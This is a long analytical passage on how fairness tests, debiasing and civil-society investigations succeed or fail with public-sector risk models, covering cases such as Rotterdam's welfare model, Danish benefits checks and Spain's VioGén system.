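| France | Lone parents heavily over-represented in checks | Irregular incomes and complex forms cause honest mistakes | Recipients, campaigners, the benefits fund |
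| Jordan | Possibly no gap between households of equal recorded size | The formula leaves out foreign husbands and their children | The women affected, Human Rights Watch |
| Hiring | Little or no gap with short prompts | Real employers describe the company and how selective it is | Researchers who tried such prompts |

In the COMPAS and French cases, simple counts showed large gaps, and people disagreed about what caused them. The hospital case is the clearest example of a model that did well on a test while the harm continued.

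### A wrong label, or no label at all

When a label is wrong, as in the hospital model, any test that relies on it has the same error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats this as a measurement problem. Health need and the risk of reoffending are what social scientists call constructs, which nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing a proxy for a construct already involves disputed judgments about what counts as a good outcome.

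Suppose officials never record a false case but miss some true ones. Then, among the flagged people in each group:

$$\text{recorded precision} = \text{true precision}\times\text{share of true cases that officials record}$$

If recorded precision is 60% in both groups, but officials record 90% of the true cases in group A and 75% in group B, true precision is 67% in A and 80% in B. The model passes a test of predictive parity even though its flags are less reliable for group A. No analysis of these records alone could reveal the difference.

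Other outcomes are missing because an agency never checked the people concerned, and random checks can fill this gap. Successful help can also hide an outcome. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a college in Ontario, Canada, that predicts which new students will not finish their programme. The college had run support schemes in the past, but the researchers had no record of who had received support. A student who would have dropped out without a tutor may appear in the data as a success, and a model could then learn that similar students need no help. The label for not finishing also groups students who ran out of money or moved to another institution with those who failed their courses.

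### Groups nobody listed and features with several meanings

A fairness test compares only the groups that somebody thought to list, and a model can treat each listed group equally while treating a combination of them badly. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Suppose an agency flags 30 of 100 migrant women, 10 of 100 migrant men, 10 of 100 native-born women and 30 of 100 native-born men. The flag rate is 20% for women, men, migrants and the native-born, yet migrant women are three times as likely to be flagged as migrant men.

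Checking every combination of traits soon divides the data into groups too small to test. Two sexes, five age bands, six origins and a yes-or-no question about children make 120 groups. Some groups are small even before traits are combined. Of the 168,550 students in the Ontario study, only 154 had a gender recorded as neither male nor female, and that category mixed non-binary students with people who hadn't answered. The data used for the final tests included 42 of them, too few to say much about how the model treated them.

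Features cause a different problem, because the same value can mean different things for different people. A car in a remote Jordanian village is one example. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes another from Denmark, where benefits officials said they would treat an address with "far too many residents" for its size as a sign of fraud. But migrant families more often live with several generations under one roof. In Gladsaxe, also in Denmark, a model for finding vulnerable children counted missed medical appointments as a sign of risk, although parents may miss them because they can't leave work.

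Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace such failures to a habit in computer science of making a problem manageable by defining its inputs and outputs and leaving out the rest. Fairness measures use only those inputs and outputs, so they leave out what a feature means to the people it describes and what officials do with a score, such as how Dutch staff chose by hand which students to visit.

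### What a check does to people

A measure that took account of the harm from wrongful checks, as well as their number, would be:

$$\text{burden on a group} = \text{share wrongly checked}\times\text{average harm of a wrongful check}$$

Amsterdam tried to equalise only the share of each group that was wrongly investigated. Suppose a model wrongly investigates 10% of each of two groups, and each investigation delays a person's money by a month. The model would meet Amsterdam's standard, even though people without savings may miss the rent while those with savings can wait.

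*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between unequal outputs, harm from the way an organisation uses them, and inequality that builds up across society. Testing a model's outputs reveals little about the last two, so someone has to follow the decisions and ask the people affected.

### Why European law has no single fairness measure

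Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that passing an agreed test would not prove a public body's model lawful. European courts have no fixed figure for how large a disadvantage must be to count as discrimination. They decide that case by case, along with whom to compare and whether the practice is justified.

Courts have also used statistics rarely and inconsistently in discrimination cases. Judges and lawyers fear a "battle of numbers" that favours whoever can afford the better analysis. Wachter and colleagues add that relying too much on statistics would leave people unprotected where the disadvantage is obvious but no figures exist. Amnesty International gives the example of a tax office that checks people with low incomes and high health-care costs. It is clear even without data that these checks will affect the chronically ill.

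Statistics can still help claimants in court establish a suspicion of discrimination, as the coalition in the French case is trying to do. Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic as a starting point for judges, but they object to treating any such figure as enough to decide a case.

### Could context have given a warning in Rotterdam?

In most of these cases, the relevant knowledge surfaced after the model had affected people. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Rotterdam could have recognised the bias in its welfare model before using it.

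The consultancy Accenture built the model and trained it on past fraud cases. It used 315 features to score about 30,000 benefit recipients, and until 2021 the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year on average. Lighthouse Reports later tested the model and found that non-Dutch mothers who were short of money scored among the highest, especially if they were young and spoke little Dutch. The city's own evaluation had found the model only slightly better than choosing people at random.

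Van Schie and colleagues went through the list of features that the city had published in 2021. These are some of those they single out:

| Feature | Importance (age = 100) | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Age at first childbirth | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
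| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |

They then compared the list with the history of Dutch welfare. In the 1970s, publicly funded research linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on benefits. Later reforms made support depend on people's efforts to find work, and political debate increasingly portrayed migrants as inactive and badly integrated. On this reading, the model's use of data on language, children and partners continued an old suspicion about who deserved help.

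The feature list gives their argument some support even without the history. It contained almost nothing about conduct, and it left out how much benefit a person had received and whether they were entitled to it. When the city removed sex in 2021, it kept age at first childbirth, defined as a mother's age minus the age of her oldest child. Only a mother can have a value for that feature, so it still identified many of the women. A person reading the definitions could have noticed this before the model scored anyone.

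But van Schie and colleagues did their analysis after journalists had exposed the bias, so they knew what to look for. They discuss 14 of the 315 features. The importance figures don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and the history they tell doesn't single out age, by far the most important feature. A careful reader could have predicted that the model would treat mothers differently, but not by how much. Such a reading is more useful for choosing what to test than as a substitute for testing.

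Amsterdam's benefit recipients had warned of problems before the pilot, but they did not anticipate that it would wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Debiasing in practice: three studies from 2026

Once a test has found a disparity, developers often try to correct the model. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested how well this works on public data from the 34 wards of Bristol, England. They built their own models to predict each ward's crime rate for different types of crime. They judged fairness by comparing wards where a given ethnic or religious group had a high share of the population with wards where its share was low:

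$$\text{gap} = \left|\text{average error in high-share wards}-\text{average error in low-share wards}\right|$$

The researchers tried four common corrections, which add, alter or reweight training records. They applied each to four kinds of model and reported results for four population groups, making 64 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it reduced the gap by more than 25%. Three attempts succeeded when the models were trained on data from 2016–2021 and tested on 2022, as a council would have to do when forecasting. Six succeeded when the years were mixed at random. Some corrections widened the gap. For wards with many Chinese residents, adding copies of records with slight random changes raised one model's gap from 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000 people.

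Bo and colleagues attribute much of this to change over time. Pandemic lockdowns cut crime, and eligibility for free school meals, one of the model's features, changed in 2018. A correction that balances old records may not balance new ones, which may also be why Amsterdam's bias reversed.

Removing race and religion from the features didn't reliably help either. One model's gap for Chinese residents stayed at about 13, although its gap for white residents fell from 2.5 to 0.6. Testing combined groups revealed further differences. The gap for African residents was only 0.04 when the researchers tested that group alone, but among wards with many African residents, errors differed by an average of 4.5 depending on the wards' religious make-up, compared with 0.4 among wards with few.

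Interpreting the gap for Chinese residents also takes local knowledge. They make up less than 1% of most wards but 7.6% of Central ward. The researchers set the cutoff between low-share and high-share wards halfway between the lowest and highest shares, so the high-share group was probably Central and very few others. A city centre has many visitors, who can be victims of crime but don't count as residents. Errors also tend to be larger where crime rates are higher. The gap may therefore have more to do with forecasting crime in a city centre than with Chinese residents.

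In the Ontario study, McConvey and colleagues examined what an organisation can do when it buys a model it cannot inspect. They built a stand-in for the college's commercial system and tried six corrections that did not require access to its internals. A flag here brings a student to an adviser's attention, so the worst error is to miss someone who is struggling. The table shows how three of the corrections changed the share of struggling students the model missed.

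| Correction | Groups compared | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace predictions judged biased | International / domestic | 56% / 44% | 77% / 44% |
| Reverse predictions with high "bias scores" | Women / men | 56% / 41% | 84% / 73% |
| Force similar flag rates | Women / men | 56% / 41% | 12% / 12% |

Replacing biased predictions went wrong because the program treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. The correction made their predictions even more favourable, so even fewer of those who were struggling would have reached an adviser. Another of the six methods also treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, but it narrowed the gap when the researchers used the actual disparity to identify the disadvantaged group.

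Using bias scores reduced the difference between women and men from 15 percentage points to 10, but only by missing far more of both. Forcing similar flag rates found nearly nine in ten struggling students but flagged about half of all students, and the researchers considered 8% to 25% realistic for the college's advisers. McConvey and colleagues call the general pattern "fairness theatre", in which the figures on a dashboard improve while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse.

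Calling international students "advantaged" is debatable. A prediction of success spares some students an unnecessary meeting but keeps help from others who need it. Judged by how often students missed help they needed, international students were worse off from the start. The exact figures come from a stand-in model and may not apply to the college's real one, but the mistaken assumption about small groups could occur anywhere.

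Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used a mathematical model to study ranking itself. Suppose a city houses families before single adults but has room for only some of the families. Let *a* be the share of refugees who live in families, *b* the share of other people who do, and *q* the share of families housed. The two groups' chances of housing are *aq* and *bq*, so:

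$$\text{difference}=(a-b)q \qquad\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{a}{b}$$

As housing becomes scarcer, *q* falls and the difference shrinks, but the ratio stays the same. Moon and Guha applied the model to shelter figures from a large North American city. If 5% of people got housing, refugees would have a 5.5% chance and everyone else a 4.4% chance. A planner may consider that gap of about one percentage point negligible, but it makes refugees' chances about 25% higher, which a person waiting for a home may notice. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%.

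The choice of measure also affects how one describes the Swedish checks, where the gap between women and men was tiny in percentage points but large as a ratio. Neither measure can show whether giving families priority is justified, since they may need housing more urgently.

### Amnesty International's case for a ban

In *Automating Suspicion*, published in June 2026, Amnesty International goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, after reviewing 133 scholarly publications. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. The ban would cover handwritten profiles as well as trained models, even if a human made the final decision. In a summary of the report, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, Amnesty International researcher Alexander Laufer says, "There is no technical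 way to fix societal issues."

A bank that suspects credit-card fraud can ask the customer whether they made the payment, and usually gets a reliable answer quickly. Benefit fraud depends on what a person intended, which may take years and a court case to establish. Agencies therefore use mistakes as the label in place of fraud, and they find more mistakes among the people they already check most.

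Amnesty International doesn't consider random checks sufficient either, because they correct only the choice of whom to check. The rules, the records and the inspectors' judgments may still disadvantage the same people. Amnesty's dispute with Algorithm Audit, the foundation that examined the Dutch student profile, centres on this point. Algorithm Audit defends responsible profiling and tests whether each criterion predicts misuse. In the student data, it found no statistical support for using education or age. Distance from parents did have predictive value, but the foundation still judged it unsuitable because it is linked to migration background.

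Amnesty International replies that nobody had documented why the education agency chose these criteria, and that this should have been enough to reject them. It would treat any pattern as spurious (a coincidence or the effect of a hidden factor) until researchers had a tested theory of its cause. Algorithm Audit answers that its standard already requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk, but Amnesty International considers that requirement too vague.

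It also questions whether such predictions can ever be accurate. In a study published in 2020, hundreds of researchers used 15 years of detailed data on families to predict six outcomes, including eviction and children's school performance, but none of their models predicted well. Finally, it argues that human-rights law makes unequal treatment linked to race or ethnicity almost impossible to justify, however strong the statistics.

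The objection to the label is convincing for the student checks, because a finding of misuse required so little evidence. But requiring a causal theory in every case goes too far. A pattern can help find mistakes even if nobody has proved its cause, and some patterns have an obvious explanation. French parents, for example, must declare incomes that change, which is a reason to check their forms but not to treat them as suspects. The 2020 study is also less relevant here, because its researchers tried to forecast events in people's lives, while a benefits office is often looking for an error already in its files.

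Amnesty International doesn't oppose all uses of fairness methods, and it accepts random selection as a replacement for profiling. To find the same number of mistakes, random checks would need to cover more cases than profiling does: nearly twice as many on the Swedish figures, and about ten times as many on the Dutch education ministry's disputed figures.

### Where the technical defence succeeds

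Statistical tests exposed or measured the disparities in COMPAS, the Dutch student checks and both versions of Amsterdam's model. In Sweden, the agency already had the data it needed, but the comparison was poorly chosen and the agency refused to act on its inspectorate's findings.

Better labels can fix some faults, most clearly in the hospital model. For COMPAS, switching to arrests for violent crime would only partly fix the problem. Jordan could correct its household count by changing a rule. The Dutch education agency would have had to change how inspectors gathered and judged evidence to get a better label.

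Random checks were enough to answer the main question about Swedish women, but the Dutch samples were too small to do the same for students of different origins. In France, random checks could show how much of the gap for lone parents comes from a higher rate of overpayments, but not whether a home visit is a reasonable response to mistakes on a form that is easy to get wrong.

Defenders of models are also right that people can do worse without them, as the results from Allegheny County and Colorado suggest. The Colorado trial is strong evidence that predictions about families can help, though child protection is not one of the three fields in which Amnesty International wants a ban. But a poor human process doesn't mean that a particular model is better. Amsterdam could not show that Smart Check was better than its caseworkers, despite measuring the bias of both.

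Finally, people who know the context can be wrong. The evidence went against three expectations that someone might form from the history of discrimination: that police would be quicker to arrest Black suspects for robbery, that every feature of the Dutch student profile would work against students with a migration background, and that newer language models would prefer white men for jobs.

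## How civil-society organisations find these harms

People who have been through a benefit check know what happened to them, but rarely know whether others had the same experience. Organisations that deal with many such people can compare their cases, ask officials for documents, test the model from outside or take the agency to court. Amnesty International's study of Danish benefits and an audit of a Spanish police tool combined several of these methods. Both found real problems but also drew conclusions that went beyond their evidence.

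### Patterns in clients' cases

Charities, unions and legal-aid lawyers may notice a pattern among their clients before anyone outside the agency has seen the model. They need only records of who those clients are and permission to compare them. In the Dutch student affair, journalists found the pattern just by asking lawyers about their clients, nearly all of whom had a migration background.

A caseload can reveal an imbalance but not its size or cause, because people become clients only after several steps. If each ratio compares a group with everyone else, then:

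$$\text{odds among clients} = \text{odds among claimants}\times\text{checking ratio}\times\text{accusation ratio}\times\text{help-seeking ratio}$$

Suppose a group makes up 20% of claimants, so the odds that a claimant belongs to it are 0.25. The agency checks members twice as often as other claimants, and accuses the same share of those it checks in both groups. Accused members are three times as likely as other accused people to go to a particular charity. The odds among the charity's clients are then 1.5, so 60% of them belong to the group. But the charity would see the same 60% if the agency checked everyone equally and accused members were six times as likely to go to it. In the Dutch case, official counts later showed that DUO had been about six times as likely to visit students with a non-European migration background, a large disparity but much smaller than the lawyers' files alone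 would suggest.

The method works badly when people don't know that a decision has gone against them. A student accused of fraud gets a letter and can take it to a lawyer. The Black patients whom the US hospital model passed over got no letter, so no legal-aid office could have noticed a pattern among them.

### Amnesty International's study in Denmark

Interviews can show how a record came about and how a check affected someone. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) combines them with official documents to study Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays many Danish benefits, including pensions, child allowances and housing benefit. By 2019 UDK was reportedly using about 60 models to find people who might be receiving money wrongly. *How We Did It*, written by Amnesty's researchers for the investigative journalism network GIJN, divides the work into three stages.

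From May 2022 to April 2023, the researchers read the relevant laws and earlier investigations, along with documents on the models that Lighthouse Reports had already obtained. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they conducted 34 interviews, with officials, politicians, academics and benefit recipients among others, and held two discussions with a total of 12 disabled people. An association of women's shelters also surveyed caseworkers for them and got replies from 25 of the 45 shelters it contacted. For the third stage, the researchers filed freedom-of-information requests with national and local authorities. They got these answers from UDK:

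| What Amnesty asked for | UDK's answer |
|---|---|
| Documents on how the models work | Redacted documents on some of the models |
| A joint audit, with access to code and data | Refused, because the data were sensitive and the details could help fraudsters |
| Risk classifications and outcomes by demographic group | Refused, because UDK held no demographic data and overwrote its records of high-risk cases |
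| A response to the findings before publication | Included one accuracy figure: 54% of the "Really Single" cases opened in 2023 were legitimate |

"Really Single" is a model for checking people who receive extra pension or child allowance because they have no partner. It repeatedly splits recipients into groups by their features to find those who differ from most others. The redacted documents included a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Features called "housing score" and "rel atypical resident score" ranked high, but UDK had blacked out how it calculated them.

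The interviews filled part of this gap. Officials said they would be suspicious if, for instance, 20 adults had registered at a two-room flat. Amnesty then looked for evidence of who lives in large households, and cites a 2022 study which found that 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived with their children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of older Arab people, 22% of older people from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan.

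This is a good reason to test the model for indirect discrimination, but it is not itself such a test. The SHAP chart shows that housing affects the model's predictions, but not which families the model flags. Three generations in a large house might not count as crowded. Amnesty International mostly writes of a "risk" of discrimination, which the evidence supports, but in places it treats discrimination by the models as established. UDK denied that discriminatory structures were part of the models' design, but gave no reasons.

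The 54% is a false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong. Amnesty responds that UDK must ensure that false positives do not occur, but an imperfect model can do that only by flagging nobody. The rate for each group would be more useful. UDK may be right that it has no data on recipients' origin, but Statistics Denmark classifies residents as immigrants, descendants of immigrants or neither. If UDK stopped overwriting its high-risk cases, the two bodies could probably produce totals for each group, as their Dutch counterparts did for the foundation Algorithm Audit.

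The interviews are also hard to connect to the models. A man Amnesty calls Charles received a letter from his municipality suggesting that he and his wife of 46 years should be registered as separated because she had moved to a nursing home. He had to sign a statement that they were still married. His story shows how badly an official definition of a couple can fit a disabled person's life, but nothing in it indicates that a model selected him. Other participants described the strain of repeated disability assessments, including one in which a caseworker called a double amputee's condition temporary, but such assessments would continue even if UDK stopped using models.

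Amnesty found participants through organisations for disabled people and migrants, and 11 of the 12 people in the discussion groups were over 50. Other people feared the authorities would retaliate if they took part. So the study can show that certain harms occur, but not how common they are.

### What outsiders can make an agency disclose

Freedom-of-information laws give organisations the right to request documents, but agencies can refuse for reasons that outsiders cannot easily check. The Swedish, French and Danish benefit agencies all argued that releasing details of their models would help people cheat.

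Spanish organisations have had more success. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a non-profit newsroom, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government had argued that disclosure would endanger its intellectual property and public security. BOSCO applies fixed legal rules, so a reader can check the code against them. The code of a trained model reveals less, because a reader also needs the weights and data on the people the model scores.

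A truthful answer can also leave out what the questioner wanted to know. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a British member of parliament, asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected group. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions replied that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures for any group. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, and that staff made all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review of whether a claim is correct is not formally a fraud investigation, a difference that would have led a benefits adviser to ask about reviews too.

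Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes a two-year project on claimants' experiences of these reviews. The unit, which trains and supports benefits advisers, worked with researchers at York Law School, and they published their report in September 2026. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) covers a claimant whom the department reviewed repeatedly although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Her account is important evidence of what a review can do to someone, but it doesn't show that a model chose her claim. Campaigners would need the department's records to find out whether one did.

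EU data-protection law gives individuals a separate right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the procedure actually used their data. If a company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interest against the individual's. But an explanation of one decision doesn't show how groups fare, so an organisation would have to persuade many people to ask and then compare the answers. An agency can also reply that a human made the decision, as France's family-benefits fund does.

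The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include AI for deciding who is entitled to public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also lets any person or organisation complain to the national authority that supervises the AI market. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand a system's documentation, but charities can't. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it may not apply to a handwritten profile like DUO's.

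The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring already applies, and Amnesty International has suggested that the Danish system falls under it. Whether it does depends on how UDK uses the scores and whether the resulting treatment is justified, which is hard to judge from redacted documents.

### Testing VioGén without access to its data

An organisation that can't get a model's data may still be able to test the model's effects using other records. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, tried this with VioGén, the interior ministry's system for protecting women who report violence by a partner or former partner. In August 2026 the system covered 104,666 women, according to Público's *VioGén detecta 27.885 casos activos de violencia machista en Andalucía* (2026).

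When a woman reported abuse, a police officer filled in a questionnaire with 35 indicators, marking each as present or absent. A formula added up the weights of those present and placed her in one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined how much protection the police gave her. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note that officers could raise the level but not lower it. The worst error is a false negative, which can leave a woman in danger without protection.

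Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how the organisation approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only with help from a member of parliament. Eticas offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted. In 2021 Eticas began an audit without the ministry's cooperation, which it calls an adversarial audit. It worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation with a network of more than 27,000 women. Over seven months they interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén, surveyed seven lawyers, and studied the developers' publications and public records of women killed by their partners.

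**What survivors described.** More than 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Another had heard officers say "VioGén" without knowing what it meant. About 35% of the women never learned their risk level, but with a sample of 31, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%, even if Eticas had chosen the women at random. Eticas goes too far when it says that these problems produced poor or biased data in 80% of cases, because a woman can find a question confusing or distressing and still answer it correctly.

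Some of the accounts describe events that the ministry's data could not contain. One migrant woman said that police refused to take her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers recorded the complaint and VioGén rated her as high risk. An analyst with the whole database would have seen a correctly assessed case but no record that the first police station had refused her complaint.

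A doctoral thesis on an earlier version of VioGén explained how the developers had set the thresholds between risk levels. They wanted few false negatives at the lowest threshold, and they wanted the number of women at each level to suit the resources available for protection. A woman's risk level therefore partly reflected police capacity at the time the developers chose the thresholds. Eticas went further and concluded that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the state can afford. But the published thresholds are fixed numbers, so more women can cross them in a year with more severe cases.

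The developers had also published accuracy figures for a separate scale, added in 2019, that warns of very serious or lethal violence. In their tests it caught 84% of the cases it was meant to catch and correctly cleared 60% of the others, and 19% of its flags were right. These figures fit together only if about one in ten of the cases tested had the outcome. But killings are much rarer than that among women who report abuse. In the first half of 2021, police received 70,723 reports and 21 women were killed. Even if all 21 had reported their partners, the same error rates would give:

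$$\text{precision for killings} = \frac{0.84\times 21}{0.84\times 21+0.40\times 70{,}702}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}600}$$

Precision would be higher if serious non-lethal attacks also counted. Low precision doesn't make the scale useless, since police time lost to false alarms matters less than a death that a warning could have prevented. But it does make the published 19% a poor guide to how often a flag is right in ordinary use, and anyone can work this out without the ministry's help.

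Eticas analysed the cases of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported their partners. It counted a woman as correctly identified if she had a protection order and as a false negative if she did not. It then compared recall, the share of true cases that a system catches.

| Women killed after reporting | Number | With a protection order | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 126 | 55 | 44% |
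| Spanish | 80 | 34 | 43% |
| Foreign | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| With children | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| Without children | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| With underage children | 68 | 30 | 44% |
| Without underage children | 53 | 24 | 45% |

Eticas concluded from this that VioGén had "systematically" given lower risk scores to women without children, with a difference in recall of 44%. The records don't support that conclusion, because they contain no VioGén scores. Eticas used protection orders, which judges issue, as a proxy for high scores, much as the US hospital used cost as a proxy for need. Eticas acknowledges this problem when it explains its method but not when it states the finding.

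The gap is also less certain than it sounds. It is 19 percentage points, which Eticas divided by the overall recall to get 44%. With only 21 women in the smaller group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 10% of the time. There is almost no difference between women with and without underage children, which makes it harder to see why having children would affect the score.

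The records also include only women who died. Suppose 100 women would be killed without help, and the authorities identify and protect 80 of them, of whom 60 survive. The dead are 20 protected women and 20 unprotected ones. An analysis of the killings therefore gives a recall of 50%, although the authorities had identified 80% of the women in danger. If protection works better for one group than another, this method can show a gap in recall where there is none.

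The same records give much stronger evidence that VioGén never assessed most of the women who were killed. Another 347 women, 73% of those killed in the areas and years studied, had never reported their partners. The interviews suggest that some women did not report because they feared their children would have to visit a violent father alone after a separation, or because they lacked legal residence and feared deportation. Even a perfect formula could not have protected these women, and a fairness test on the ministry's own database would have left them out.

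### Joining the people who design or oversee a model

An organisation that advises an agency during development can object while changes are still easy to make. It needs early access to the plans, members with time for meetings, and an agency willing to change its plans. Amsterdam's Participatieraad had the access and the time, and persuaded the city to remove some features, but could not stop the project. In Spain, Eticas found that nobody had approached women's organisations about VioGén, either when the ministry designed the system or when it later changed it.

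A seat on a committee can also give an organisation documents that are useful in court, as it did for those suing the French family-benefits fund. But an agency can cite the committee as a sign of public approval, even if it rejected the members' advice. An organisation can protect itself by publishing its objections, if the committee's rules allow it.

### Going to court

A lawsuit can force an agency to give reasons, and sometimes to hand over data or stop using a model. It requires a claimant with the right to sue, money for lawyers and several years. A court may also rule without examining how the model works, as in the BOSCO case, which concerned access to the code and not whether the program was fair.

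A court can question a definition that a fairness test does not check. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the South African government over a monthly grant for people with little or no income. The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants had brought the case. The government checked applicants' bank accounts automatically and treated money coming in as income, even if a relative had lent it. A fairness test that used the same definition of income would have counted rejections based on these loans as correct. The government appealed, so the ruling may not be final.

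Which claims can be brought depends on the country's law. French law bans discrimination linked to economic vulnerability, but the US has no general equivalent. US federal policy has also turned against disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money.

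Job applicants can still bring these claims themselves under employment law, as they are doing against Workday. The retreat matters more for services such as hospitals and child protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the main civil-rights law on federally funded programmes. That leaves enforcement to the federal agencies. Even where people can sue, they may not get the most useful evidence. Workday, for example, can withhold its own bias tests from the applicants under attorney-client privilege.

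### Cost, timing and the organisation's own interests

The Danish study and the British project on benefit reviews each took about two years, and the British project had money from a charity, the Legal Education Foundation. Few organisations that help claimants every day can afford a project that long, or employ someone who can interpret a SHAP chart. Amnesty has a team of seven for such work. Smaller groups depend on partnerships like the one between Eticas, which knew how to analyse data, and the Ana Bella Foundation, which knew survivors.

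This research also strains the people affected. Survivors had to go back over their experience of reporting abuse, and Danish recipients worried about reprisals from an agency they depended on for money. Eticas reduced the strain by using an interviewer experienced in gender violence and letting the women skip questions, but an organisation should still ask whether it will learn anything new from another round of interviews.

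Investigations also tend to start late. VioGén had been running for 14 years when Eticas began its audit, and UDK had been paying benefits for ten years when Amnesty began its study. By then an agency has staff, contracts and savings targets that depend on the system, and many people have already lost money or protection.

An organisation doesn't automatically speak for everyone a model affects. The 31 women Eticas interviewed had all reported their partners, although most abused women in Spain do not. The audit's account of women who don't report abuse comes partly from women who eventually did and from representatives of the foundation. These sources may be right about the obstacles, but women who never approached the police or a charity might have given other reasons.

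Organisations also have their own aims. Amnesty campaigns for a ban on risk profiling, so a finding that a model needs only a better label would be of limited use to it. Eticas recommends that the law require independent audits of systems like VioGén, and it sells audits to governments and companies. These interests are a reason to look closely wherever a conclusion is stronger than the data behind it, as with the women without children, but they don't make the findings false. The same caution applies to studies of VioGén's accuracy, most of which, according to Eticas, come from people who helped develop it or who have ties to the ministry or the police.

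### How often do findings change a system?

Calculating a success rate would require a list of all outside investigations, including the unsuccessful ones. In some known cases the model was withdrawn, and in others it was not. DUO stopped using its student profile after journalists reported on it, and the Swedish agency withdrew its model after an investigation by journalists and an inquiry by the regulator. Amnesty International describes two earlier Danish examples. In 2019, the municipality of Gladsaxe dropped its model for finding vulnerable children after a public outcry over privacy. A model that predicted long-term unemployment was also discontinued after a journalist and academics found that its use of people's origin was discriminatory.

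But COMPAS is still in use a decade after ProPublica's article, and Jordan has kept its formula. France replaced its model with one that ranks lone parents about as highly as before. Publicity seems to work fastest when a minister or city can simply stop the checks. A system is harder to give up when someone must still decide which defendants to release or which women to protect.

Even when a system changes, the cause may be unclear. In January 2025 Spain introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has the "unappreciated" level that Eticas had criticised. But Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) attributes the redesign to a 2023 decision that the old platform could not be modified further, and does not mention the audit. Dropping the label also may not have given anyone more protection. In Navarre, 791 of the 1,956 active cases were at that level in February 2025, and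 another 781 were at "low". If all the "unappreciated" cases moved up to "low", 80% of the region's cases would be in the new lowest category.

On 1 December 2026 Spain's acting interior minister announced a more substantial change, a new police assessment with indicators for digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). The next government will have to put it into use. More than four years earlier, survivors and lawyers had told Eticas that the questionnaire paid too little attention to psychological abuse, including stalking on social media. But the ministry may have reached a similar conclusion independently, since *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that it chose the new factors after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings.

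The ministry is still under pressure to disclose more. In November 2026, Spain's transparency council gave it ten days to hand over records of technical incidents in both versions of VioGén (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). These records might reveal breakdowns that neither survivors nor researchers could have detected.

### Inspectors, equality bodies and universities

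State inspectors can often demand data that campaigners have to request. Amnesty's account of the Dutch childcare affair relied heavily on the data protection authority's investigation. But an inspector's remit may cover only part of the problem. A privacy regulator can rule that an agency processed data unlawfully without deciding whether it checked the right people. The Swedish regulator closed its case once the agency it was investigating had stopped using the model.

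Equality bodies know discrimination law and can support people who could not afford to bring a case. They can also give a court their opinion, as France's Défenseur des droits did in the family-benefits case. But they often depend on complaints, and people seldom complain about a model they have never heard of.

Academics usually have more statistical expertise than either, and time to try several explanations. But without the hospital's cooperation, the researchers who exposed the bias in the US health-care model would have been in much the same position as Eticas. Academics can also examine questions that an accuracy study leaves out. For example, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, 2025) assesses VioGén and two other systems from a human rights perspective.

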